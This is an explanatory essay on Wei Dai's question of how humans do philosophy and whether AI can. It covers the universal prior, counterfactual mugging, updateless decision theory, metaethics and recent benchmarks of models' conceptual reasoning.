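# Wei Dai's "Metaphilosophical Mysteries" and whether AI can do philosophy

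## The 2010 question: how people find faults in their own theories of reasoning

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people do it and how they could do it well. The subject entered discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash that the Bitcoin white paper cites. In July 2010, Dai published a short post called *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. He asked how people manage to do philosophy at all, and in particular how they notice flaws in their best theories of reasoning.

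His reason for asking was practical. He thought that people who wanted to build a safe AI would have to do one of two things. They could solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy and build in the answers, or they could understand philosophy itself well enough to program a machine to do it. Either way they would have only decades. Dai was not optimistic, but understanding philosophy seemed to him slightly easier than finishing it, or at least fewer people had tried. (He later argued at more length that the problem is urgent.)

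Dai chose probability and decision theory as his example of philosophical progress. People began with no concept of probability, then studied gambles, and over a few centuries developed a formal account of an ideal reasoner. Some people, including Dai, later concluded that this account was probably wrong or incomplete.

### The ideal reasoner

The first of the picture's three parts is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising probabilities by conditioning on what you have observed. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and you think the two equally likely. Ten heads in a row are certain if the coin is two-headed and have a 1 in 1,024 chance if it is fair, so seeing them raises your probability that the coin is two-headed from 1/2 to 1,024/1,025. Because updating multiplies the starting probability, a hypothesis that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever you observe.

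An expected utility maximiser is an agent that uses such probabilities to choose what to do. For each act, it multiplies the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total.

The universal prior gives the agent its probabilities before it has seen anything. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a recent account. The prior treats everything the agent will ever observe as one long string of 0s and 1s. Every computer program that could have printed the string so far counts as a possible explanation, and a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To predict the next symbol, the agent compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 0 to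 the total weight of those that continue with a 1. Since some program produces each computable pattern, the agent will eventually learn to predict any such pattern. No machine can calculate the weights exactly, so real systems could only approximate the universal prior.

Dai's argument about this ideal reasoner runs roughly as follows:

1. People have come to see that expected utility maximisation with Bayesian updating and the universal prior is wrong or incomplete.
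2. An agent that ran on exactly those theories could not come to see this.
3. Such an agent could still be highly intelligent.
4. So people have some ability that high intelligence does not guarantee.

Dai called this philosophical ability. He did not know what it consisted of and offered only three brief guesses about where it came from. He also did little in the post to defend the claims leading up to this idea, and several commenters complained. Some doubted that there was any agreed progress to explain. Dai answered that professional philosophers were nearly unanimous in favour of Bayesian updating and expected utility, but readers who had talked to philosophers about it reported much less agreement. How many philosophers agree does not settle much, because the argument depends on whether the faults are genuine and whether the maximiser is unable to detect them. Judging that requires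 reading the earlier writings Dai linked to.

### A box that answers the halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined an advanced alien civilisation offering to sell Earth black boxes that can. A box takes one query an hour, and nobody may open it. Scientists test a free sample extensively and find no errors, and many people are ready to buy. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a universal prior, in which every hypothesis is a computer program. No program corresponds to a world containing a box that solves the halting problem. The AI therefore gives that world a probability of zero, concludes that the sample has answered correctly by chance, and forbids the sale.

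Dai took the story to show that the formula misses part of what people mean by learning from experience. People would find the aliens' claim very unlikely at first, but enough evidence would convince them. Dai looked for a repair and did not find one. A prior based on a stronger imaginary computer, with a halting oracle inside it, gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for that stronger computer. A prior that instead measures simplicity by the length of a description in formal set theory has the same problem with a box that decides the truth of every statement in set theory, because such a box has no finite description in that language.

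A few years later he found a shorter argument that seems to cover every candidate. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, takes any prior P, chooses an extremely small number, and considers the first object to which P gives a probability below that number. This description of the object is short, so a prior that favours things with short descriptions ought to give the object a decent probability. P by definition does not, so P is not truly universal.

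A closely related regress appears in the mathematics of prediction. Following an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Sterkenburg proves that no computable method can learn every computable sequence. For any such method, one can write a program that always prints a symbol to which the method gave a probability of one half or less. More powerful methods have the same problem, since versions of the proof work at every higher level of computing power. So the problem Dai found is not specific to the formula he chose.

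### What the mistake costs

It is less clear that the mistake harms the agent, an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, raised in the 2009 discussion and again under the 2010 post. In his view, the universal prior is a mixture of all the computable ways of predicting the world, not an assumption that the world itself is computable. Human thought, if it is computable, is one of those ways.

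The point has a short proof. Under log loss, a predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that came up has a loss of −log₂ p bits. A fifty-fifty guess adds 1 bit, and a symbol given a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10. If a computable predictor has starting weight w in the mixture, then the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that this predictor gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most −log₂ w bits, which depends on the predictor but not on the length of the sequence. The proof doesn't assume that a computable process produced the sequence. The LessWrong writer cousin_it, in *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* (2011), also concluded that no computable human can beat the universal prior on log score by more than a constant, even in an uncomputable universe.

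An agent that put each of the alien box's correct answers down to luck would lose 1 bit per answer, or 1,048,576 bits over the first 2²⁰ programs. The universal prior does far better, because its total loss on a sequence cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence (give or take a constant), and for halting answers there is a very short one. If you know how many of the first n programs halt, you can run all n side by side until that many have stopped, then mark the rest as running for ever. The only sizeable input is the count, which fits into 21 bits for 2²⁰ programs. In general the loss grows only about as fast as log n. So the AI in Dai's story does worse than its prior would make it do. A true universal agent would give no weight to the statement "this is a halting oracle" but would still predict the box's answers almost perfectly, including answers that the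 humans who believe in the box could not work out for themselves.

It could even believe something very close to the truth. One commenter in 2010 pointed out that a box which recognises every program with a proof of halting shorter than some enormous length is computable in principle. The universal prior gives such a box a positive probability, and nobody with the resources of the actual universe could tell it from a true halting oracle. Another reader, who had defended Dai on the oracle for much of the thread, withdrew that defence after thinking about Yudkowsky's reply for two days.

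Dai accepted the bound on log loss but denied that it settles how well an agent will do when it has to act. To show this, he built a betting game based on the Busy Beaver numbers. Roughly speaking, BB(n) is the length of the longest string of 1s that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with n internal states can print before it halts, and it grows faster than any computable function. The players watch a sequence of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round they may bet on 0, which pays 1 if a zero comes up and nothing otherwise, or on 1, which pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whatever comes up.

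A human who understands the sequence always takes the tiny sure payment, because those payments add up to vastly more than 1 before the next zero arrives. After each zero, the universal agent's prior gives noticeable weight to every position that has a short description based on the earlier sequence, such as twice the last Busy Beaver number, or three times its square plus four. At each of those positions, the agent gives a zero a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and bets on it. Later Busy Beaver numbers have no such short descriptions, so these bets all fail, and over an endless game the agent falls behind by an unlimited amount. Dai also gave a version in which each run of ones is at most 2¹⁰¹ longer than the last, to answer the objection that the failures become too rare to matter.

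Both results can be true because they use different scores. The universal prior's total log loss is even smaller on the Busy Beaver sequence than on the halting sequence, because zeros are so rare that the loss grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. If the human's bets expressed her probabilities, she would lose more than 100 bits every time a zero came up. Her advantage comes from the lopsided payoffs and from her ability to prove that one strategy beats another without calculating the odds in any round. Marcus Hutter, who developed much of the theory of universal agents, made the same distinction in a reply to Aram (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*. He said that a Bayesian mixture is enough under log loss, but that other losses call for other ways of combining predictors.

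So an agent that uses the universal prior can lose bets as well as misdescribe the world, though Dai had to work to find bets it would lose, and it loses 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on each. The defence is weaker than it looks for any system that people could build, because a working system has to stop approximating at some point and issue a prediction. Sterkenburg notes that the guarantee no longer holds once a computable rule decides when to stop.

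One commenter objected to the word "wrong" and suggested that if an agent loses money on Busy Beaver sequences, making money may not be its goal. Another replied that this argument works for choices but not for beliefs, since an agent that loses because it expected different symbols has made an error whatever its goals are. That seems right for the universal prior, but goals are harder to set aside when the supposed error is in Bayesian updating.

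### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), by Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer. A being called Omega, which predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Omega would have given you $10,000 on heads, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You did not know about the game beforehand, so you could not have bound yourself by a contract, and you will never meet Omega again.

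Before the toss, an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and one that refuses has an expected value of $0. But the agent learns of the game only after the toss. If it updates on tails, it gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 no longer affects its calculation. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so it refuses. Every agent that updates this way therefore turns down a gamble it would have judged excellent before the toss.

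Dai had already proposed a theory on which the agent pays. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, set out what soon became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent does not use an observation to discard the possible worlds that the observation rules out. It asks what would follow, across all the worlds it cares about, if its own decision procedure responded to that observation in one way or another. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a later and tidier version, in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. A policy f assigns an output to every possible input, and its value is

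EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the value of E. The agent finds the best policy before it receives any input, and then looks up what that policy prescribes.

In the mugging, an agent that starts with $100 and has a policy of paying ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, for an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it keeps its $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. The agent has already taken tails into account in comparing the policies, so it pays when Omega announces tails. At these stakes, paying is the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect, as long as they are right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

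UDT keeps what is useful in updating. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and its answer is scored by log loss. The best policy is to give the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball is drawn, the answer falls from 1/2 to 4/9, the same as with Bayesian updating. The two approaches differ only when the payoff in one possible world depends on what the agent would have done in another, and Dai's claim that updating is wrong concerns those cases.

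### Whether the maximiser could repair itself

The two standard decision theories are causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges it by what it is evidence for. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents following either theory refuse Omega's deal once the coin has landed but would agree to it if asked in advance. An updating agent of either kind therefore has a reason to edit its own code if it can.

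A commenter on the 2010 post used Newcomb's problem, a similar puzzle about a predictor, to point out that the edit would be incomplete. It is incomplete in the mugging too. Suppose a causal agent considers on Monday whether to edit itself. If Omega will inspect its code on Tuesday or later, becoming an agent that pays is worth $4,950 in expectation, so it makes the edit. If Omega has already made its prediction, no edit can change it, and a promise to pay could only cost the agent $100. So the agent writes itself a rule to pay if the prediction comes after the edit and refuse if it came before. A UDT agent would pay in both cases.

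The second step of Dai's argument is therefore too strong as he put it. The maximiser can discover that updating will cost it money and change its conduct, though it does not arrive at the general principle and keeps an exception that it has no reason to drop. It cannot make even a partial correction of this kind to its prior. It has to use its current prior to judge whether a different one would serve it better, and the current one always looks best when judged that way. A world with zero probability adds nothing to any expected utility, so the agent never sees a gain in preparing for it. Dai's claim that the maximiser is stuck holds up well here, although the examples in which being stuck does any harm are more exotic.

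### Whether paying is right

All this assumes that a rational agent should pay Omega, which many people deny. Nesov himself posed it as a question. The case against paying is that the coin has already landed, you can no longer get the $10,000, and paying makes the world worse for you in every respect you can still affect. LessWrong's page on the problem notes that people are more willing to pay if they imagine a world in which Omega makes such offers regularly.

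In the comments under Nesov's post, the best argument for paying starts with the case where the coin lands heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, except that you are someone who would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were someone who pays. The commenter argued that since heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that person now, which means handing over the money when Omega asks.

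Another commenter answered with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to everyone who would have refused Omega, and no one else. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying earns $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and the policy of refusing earns $10,000 × p. Refusing earns more once p is above about one third. Defenders replied that in Nesov's story Omega is standing in front of you and No-mega is not. That reply fits poorly with UDT, which is supposed to choose its policy from the standpoint before Omega appeared. Whether a UDT agent pays therefore depends on which predictors it thought it might meet, and Nesov's $4,950 applies to one particular set of expectations.

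Some academic philosophers have raised a more basic doubt. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz criticises a later theory from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that, like UDT, judges how rational a way of choosing is by how well it turns out for the agent. He argues that in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it is rational to take both boxes because doing so guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who take both leave with $1,000 and almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1 million. On this view, people who refuse to pay in the mugging have done nothing wrong and have simply met someone who rewards a different disposition. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended standard decision theory on related grounds in 2004, arguing that if a rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves in advance, that doesn't count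 against the rule. But academic philosophers disagree about this defence too. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) found that it has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and recommended rejecting it.

Both sides may be partly right. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats paying as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory, and arrives at the same recommendations. An agent could then update correctly, know that the $10,000 is gone, and pay anyway. If so, people have found something missing from the theory of the ideal reasoner rather than an error in Bayesian updating, which supports "incomplete" but not "wrong" in Dai's phrase "wrong or incomplete". A maximiser that had already updated on tails, and had no such commitment among its goals, would still keep its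 $100.

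## Why humans can do philosophy at all, and whether its truths are objective

Dai's puzzle arises only if people have made some progress in philosophy, and many of his readers doubted that they have. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* gives the history of probability and decision theory, up to the recent doubts about the ideal reasoner, as an example of such progress. One commenter replied that philosophers agree on almost none of these achievements, and that a field usually becomes more reliable as it becomes less like philosophy.

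### Has philosophy made progress?

The commenters first tried to settle the matter with a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. One of them pointed out that this is a poor test, because someone can maximise expected utility and still care about not doing wrong herself. A graduate student in philosophy thought that few philosophers who study knowledge reject degrees of belief or deny that these should obey the laws of probability. He added that few of their traditional debates had been put into Bayesian terms and solved.

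Newcomb's problem is a better test because it is about decision theory itself. You can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking only the closed one. The rest did not choose a side. Robert Nozick had published the problem in 1969, so philosophers still disagreed after half a century. But the two camps mostly accept that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and disagree about how to calculate it. This fits the view that the older steps in Dai's example are fairly secure and the latest is in dispute.

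This is awkward for Dai, since the latest step is the one his maximiser cannot take. The older steps still need explaining, though, because people had to invent their theory of probability, whereas the maximiser is given one at the start.

Another commenter suggested that philosophy looks unproductive because a question stops counting as philosophy once it has a definite answer. Physics was once called natural philosophy, and economics began as an offshoot of moral philosophy. Dai agreed. When someone asked whether anything had left philosophy in the past 150 years, readers mentioned psychology and mathematical logic, which had separated by about 1930. The logics of possibility, time and knowledge remained part of philosophy until Saul Kripke put them on a firm basis around 1960, and computer scientists now use them. A sceptic could say that this is a matter of labels, because admirers of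 philosophy count most great thinkers of the past as philosophers, while its critics exclude anyone who did something useful.

Dai asked those who credited mathematics how anyone turns a field into mathematics except by doing philosophy, since real problems are not already equations. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* makes a similar point about physicists, who can mostly ignore philosophy because earlier philosophical work set the conceptual boundaries of their field. One critic replied to Dai that Galileo and Newton made physics mathematical without doing philosophy, and another that successful mathematics had inspired rational philosophy.

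Dai seems to be right about probability, at least. Before anyone could prove a theorem about degrees of belief, someone had to decide that beliefs come in degrees and what would make one degree better than another. It hardly matters whether we call that work philosophy. One reader observed that you could replace "philosophy" with "LessWrong" throughout the post and the problem would be much the same, because people would still be debating the foundations of their own reasoning and would still need to explain how they can do that.

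### Three explanations

Natural selection favours abilities that help an organism survive and reproduce. Dai could not see how being able to criticise theories of reasoning would have helped foragers or early farmers, so he would have expected humans to make almost no philosophical progress. He offered three possible explanations for the progress they have made, but did not know how to choose between them. Nearly all possible minds might have the ability, with utility maximisers a rare exception. Evolution might have produced it as a side effect of selection for something else, or humans might have been lucky.

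If the ability is nearly universal, AI developers have little to do, because almost any capable system would come to question its own assumptions unless someone built it like the maximiser. Dai had some sympathy for this idea. One commenter had pointed out that a philosophical blind spot could also prevent people from noticing it, so the lack of known examples doesn't prove there are none. Dai agreed that nobody could be sure, but thought there was a reasonable chance that humans have no such blind spots. With sufficient intelligence, a single ability to philosophise might be enough to overcome any blind spot.

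The same facts would fit a mind with no such single ability. Another commenter suggested that people use so many unrelated rules of thumb that there is no subject on which all of them fail at once. If so, an AI built around one elegant principle is likely to get stuck, while a messier system might not. Somebody then asked what decides which rule is correct when two conflict, and whether that process is the philosophical ability. The only answer was that stronger rules might outweigh weaker ones, or that the rules might settle into some balance, and the person who gave it admitted to having no evidence. A related proposal traced updateless decision theory to human feelings about pride and honour. Dai replied that he first thought of the theory while working on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to infer from one's own existence as an observer.

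The meaning of "nearly universal" is also unclear. A commenter thought the claim would be true on some definitions of the space of possible minds and false on others. For predictions about AI, only the minds people are likely to build matter, and a claim about those could be tested.

### Storytelling, politics and the stars

Several readers preferred the side-effect explanation. One argued that selection favoured telling stories and winning political arguments, and that creatures selected this way should be able to do philosophy, but not very well, which is what we find. Another mentioned the theory that sexual selection favoured the ability to manipulate others and to resist manipulation, but did not know how to test it. Resisting manipulation seems the more promising explanation, because a listener who can find the flaw in a bad argument avoids being cheated, whereas a speaker gains by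 persuading people whether or not the conclusion is true. If the ability to do philosophy grew out of finding such flaws, whether an AI acquires it would depend on whether its training rewards a similar skill.

One respondent parodied Dai's post, keeping his wording but asking why humans are so unreasonably good at astronomy. In the parody, our ancestors had no need to study galaxies, and webcams and weasels cannot make out distant stars, so perhaps stargazing ability is nearly universal among eyes, or a side effect of watching for predators, or luck. The point is that this ability is not mysterious, because eyes that evolved for other purposes can also see stars, and people built telescopes to see the rest.

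The parody defeats part of Dai's case. An ability is not surprising merely because it was useless to our ancestors, since a general-purpose organ often has uses that played no part in its evolution. But these extra uses are not guaranteed. One reader noted that without glasses, he could barely see the stars with his left eye but could certainly see a predator.

The comparison with astronomy fails for the maximiser, which has no independent check on its prior. An astronomer with weak eyes can learn from other evidence that there is more to see, and then build a better instrument. Philosophy sometimes corrects the standard people use to judge corrections, and nothing in astronomy explains how. The parody leaves open why humans differ from maximisers.

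Luck is the hardest explanation to test. A commenter noted that only a mind capable of abstract reflection would ask why it can reflect, so the fact that humans have this ability is no evidence that it was likely to evolve. If humans got this ability by luck, intelligence could grow without it, and developers would have to copy it from people or work out what it is.

### If evolution did it without trying

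In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog turns the evolutionary puzzle into an argument for optimism. People know many things that they cannot directly verify, such as that stars continue to exist after receding out of sight, that the universe is not five minutes old, and, more controversially, that some once-popular philosophical theories are false. Evolution selected for reproduction, and this knowledge came as a by-product of general intelligence and a set of intuitions. Developers will aim much more directly at AI that thinks clearly about important subjects, so in the limit they should get AI that is better at philosophy than people are. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

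The essay considers several ways this could fail. Moral facts might be facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, which would explain why people have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the nature of time and the existence of God do not depend on our attitudes, and that an AI could still investigate what people would value. Answering some questions might require consciousness, since a system that feels no pain may not grasp why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI will pick up many human intuitions from its training data, and that if this is not enough, people should build conscious AI for the purpose. A harder problem is that careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, so a mind that began with the wrong intuitions could become coherent but remain mistaken. The essay concludes that superintelligence may or may not bring philosophical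 ability with it.

Some of the examples are too easy, because a mind can know such things and still lack the ability Dai was asking about. An agent with a universal prior would probably also reject a five-minute-old universe, since a program that starts with ready-made fossils and memories should be longer than one that produces them from simple laws. The comparison between evolution and developers has a more serious weakness. Designers would get Dai's maximiser if they aimed directly at ideal reasoning by building their best theory of it. Aiming at ideal reasoning helps if they know what it is, or if they leave the system able to find out that they were wrong. Evolution never committed humans to a theory of reasoning, which may be part of why they can criticise the theories they invent.

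A reader who returned to Dai's post after eight years distinguished philosophical skills from philosophical ideas. In this reader's account, people like to find simple approximations to things, including their own decisions. Some are narrow, such as the rule that chocolate is usually nice, and others are broad, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C usually prefers A to C. We call the broadest ones philosophy. A creature that made decisions differently but had the same urge to simplify would be just as good at philosophy but would end up with different ideas. If so, an AI could be a skilled philosopher and still reach conclusions that people would not accept. Carlsmith also takes this possibility seriously in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. The reader's account is believable for ethics, but it fits the case against the universal prior less well, because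 that case rests partly on proofs about computation that do not depend on how humans make decisions.

### Is a wrong prior wrong for every mind?

Dai raised the same issue in the second half of his post. If the universal prior and Bayesian updating are wrong, they seem to be wrong for everyone. A maximiser that cannot recognise this looks defective, and its failure does not look like evidence that the matter is subjective. Dai shared this intuition but asked how anyone could check it.

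Ethics made the question harder. Yudkowsky had identified morality with a very complicated computation particular to human minds, and Dai thought it hard to find a better account. Rationality does not seem to depend on the details of human minds. Yet morality and rationality both concern what an agent ought to do, and the maximiser would ignore our answers to either.

One commenter thought the difference between rationality and morality was partly an illusion. We can easily imagine an amoral agent that wants only paperclips but can be persuaded to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gets it more paperclips. No similar argument would persuade it to stop making them. This makes rationality look universal, when in fact it applies to a larger group of agents than morality does. Moral agents are those that respond to moral arguments, and rational agents are those that respond to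 arguments about rationality, so neither kind of argument persuades a mind outside its group.

This explains the appearance well. Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to care whether its methods work, while only particular goals give it a reason to care about cruelty. A theorem is also different from the advice people draw from it. If one policy earns more than another on a given sequence of bets, that is true for every mind, and the maximiser could prove it. But no proof forces a mind to accept the further claim that an agent should therefore change its prior.

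Dai made a similar distinction in 2011, in a comment under *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*. "If you want X, you ought to do Y" can in principle become a mathematical statement about decision theory, if there is a right decision theory, but a bare "I ought to do X" may not mean anything. That condition is itself normative, since a "right" decision theory is a standard that agents ought to follow. *Realism and Rationality* finds a tension of this kind among rationalists, many of whom deny that there are objective truths about what anyone should do while holding positions that seem to require such truths.

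In 2013, Dai suggested that "should" usually means better by some shared standard that motivates both speaker and listener. This covers both a gangster who says the gang should kill an informer and a decision theorist who says you should take one box. The decision theorist's advice sounds more objective because more agents share its standard. A reader objected that you can sensibly tell someone he should do something even if he accepts no standard that recommends it. People do talk that way, especially about morality, so Dai's account leaves out something many speakers mean.

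The choice of the universal prior may not be an objective matter. In the 2010 discussion, Dai said he leaned towards thinking that choosing a prior is more like choosing a utility function than choosing a decision theory, though he was very unsure. Someone might think so because, in the formula for updateless decision theory, a history's probability and value affect the agent's choices only through their product. If you halve a history's probability under every policy and double its value, every choice stays the same. An agent that gives uncomputable worlds a probability of zero therefore acts just like one that thinks they are possible but does not care what happens in them.

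On this reading, the AI that refused to buy the aliens' halting box had strange preferences but made no error. That is hard to accept about an agent that actually lives in such a world and keeps losing bets, because it would have to be indifferent to everything around it, including its own losses. Still, this reading weakens Dai's opening assumption that the prior is objectively flawed.

But he also wrote that he sometimes suspected that asking which utility function is right is much like asking which decision theory is right, and that there is an objective morality people are not yet good enough at philosophy to find. In that case, an AI that could correct its decision theory might correct its values too. If moral arguments instead work only on agents that already respond to them, an AI built to make paperclips could fix every fault in its reasoning and still go on making paperclips.

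## What philosophy is, and whether machine learning could reproduce it

In 2010 Dai did not know what philosophical ability consisted of. His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) offered several overlapping descriptions of philosophy and a rough model of how people do it. He also asked whether a machine learning system could learn to do philosophy by training on what philosophers produce.

### Questions without a method

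Dai describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions, or with questions they have no established method for answering. A chemist knows how to find a compound's melting point, but someone who wonders whether insects deserve moral concern has no such method, because people learn their moral habits mostly from dealing with other people. The insect question is an example of distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets cases unlike those it learned from. Dai thought that machine learning systems extrapolate to such cases more or less at random, whereas people sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused and start to reason about it.

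One commenter replied that a Bayesian agent could feel confused too. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times and then tails, the agent becomes less sure what kind of coin it is and should change its bets until it has learned more. But this agent only moves probability among hypotheses it already had, so it would still rule out the aliens' halting box.

Dai suspected that philosophy can deal with any kind of problem, but very slowly. So people have used it mainly to find faster methods. For example, they used it to work out how to do science, and then used science to answer questions about nature.

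Mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof, which others check line by line, perhaps with a few more rounds to find and repair gaps. Dai thought there might be no fixed number of rounds of debate that would settle every philosophical question. Another commenter explained that each step of a proof follows from agreed axioms and takes little time to check, but philosophers have no agreed list of permitted steps, so a new argument can overturn one that everybody had accepted. For example, philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. If you read the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, you have a justified true belief about the time but do not seem to know it.

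### Convergence without a signal

Dai compared philosophy to a general Turing machine, a variant from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that can edit what it has already printed. An ordinary Turing machine must stop to give its answer, but a general Turing machine solves a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the final version is correct, even if it never stops running.

Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary machine can. It prints "runs forever" and then runs the program it has to classify. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "halts". It makes at most one edit and always ends up with the right answer. But if you look after a billion steps and see "runs forever", you can't tell whether that answer is final. Dai thought philosophers are in much the same position, since they may already have the right answer to a question without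 knowing it.

Philosophy may be less reliable than this comparison suggests. The machine in the example provably reaches the truth, while philosophers might settle on a mistake or keep changing their minds.

Dai wrote that if you had one such machine and no other way to solve important problems, you would want to work out how it functions and make copies. You could also train a system to imitate its visible behaviour, but the machine may have an internal state you cannot observe, and without understanding the machine you have no good way to know that the imitation will converge on the same answers. Suppose you had watched the halting machine for a million steps on each program. An imitation that never changed its answer after that point would match everything you had seen but be wrong about every program that halts later.

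### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

Dai then divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- A: people propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- B: they evaluate the ones they have.
- C: what they have heard changes a hidden mental state, which alters how they propose and evaluate in future.

A student who reads Gettier, for instance, may give up a definition of knowledge and start looking for lucky accidents that would refute other definitions.

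Evaluation looks like the easiest part to learn. Developers could train a model to predict which arguments people will find good, then search for the arguments that score highest. Dai gave this some chance of working, but he did not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts was safe. He thought it would be very hard or impossible to capture with machine learning how people propose ideas, because there is too little training data, or how their hidden state changes, because nobody can observe it.

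Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compared the problem to one that image generators had at the time, when they produced beautiful landscapes but hands with six fingers. Good pictures of hands were a small part of their training data, just as good philosophy is a small part of the text that language models learn from. But people understand hands, can photograph more of them, and can see at once when a picture is wrong, none of which is true of philosophy. Dai later added that the generators had become much better at hands, although leading models still could not count fingers. When shown a picture with eight fingers, three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve.

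A commenter on the 2019 post proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning, improving them, and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning kept out of the training data. If the models still agreed as they improved, people could act on answers that most models rated acceptable, where agreement meant only that the other models did not predict an answer would be disastrous. Dai replied that this could work but seemed much riskier than understanding philosophy or giving a group of excellent thinkers unlimited time in a safe place. The models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had tested because nobody yet knew it existed.

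Another commenter doubted that anyone could solve metaphilosophy before making much more progress on ordinary philosophical problems, comparing the task to programming a robot to walk, which is harder than walking. Dai answered that people already know how to do philosophy, though they do it slowly. He added that a general method can be easier to find than the answers it produces. For example, a programmer can give an AI a good decision theory without understanding every decision the AI will face.

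### Tests of current models

Language models can now evaluate arguments far better than chance, as Dai thought they might. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of models. On one measure, a model that ranks two critiques of the same text in the wrong order receives a penalty equal to the gap between the expert's two scores. Random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model, had 0.080.

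The mistakes could still be crude. One text in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is wrong because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. (A better critique pointed to the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.) Three experts gave the bad critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

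The experts' ratings were closer to one another than to those of GPT-5, the best model. On 209 critiques that two experts had rated, the second expert's ratings differed from the first's by 0.139 on a combined measure, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. The experts resolved most of their large disagreements through discussion. In one case, raters who disagreed about a critique's conclusion still agreed on how strong the critique was. So there seems to be something for a model to learn here beyond the experts' opinions, though one person supplied about two thirds of the ratings and five others supplied the rest.

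*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that combines three tests. A larger version of the critique test, with 1,461 critiques, counts for 60 per cent. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the scores, the score on this test is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Another 20 per cent depends on consistency, such as whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. The remaining 20 per cent comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve predictors or copies of oneself, as in Newcomb's problem.

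Because experts disagree, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would get only about 85 on the critiques. The highest realistic total is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

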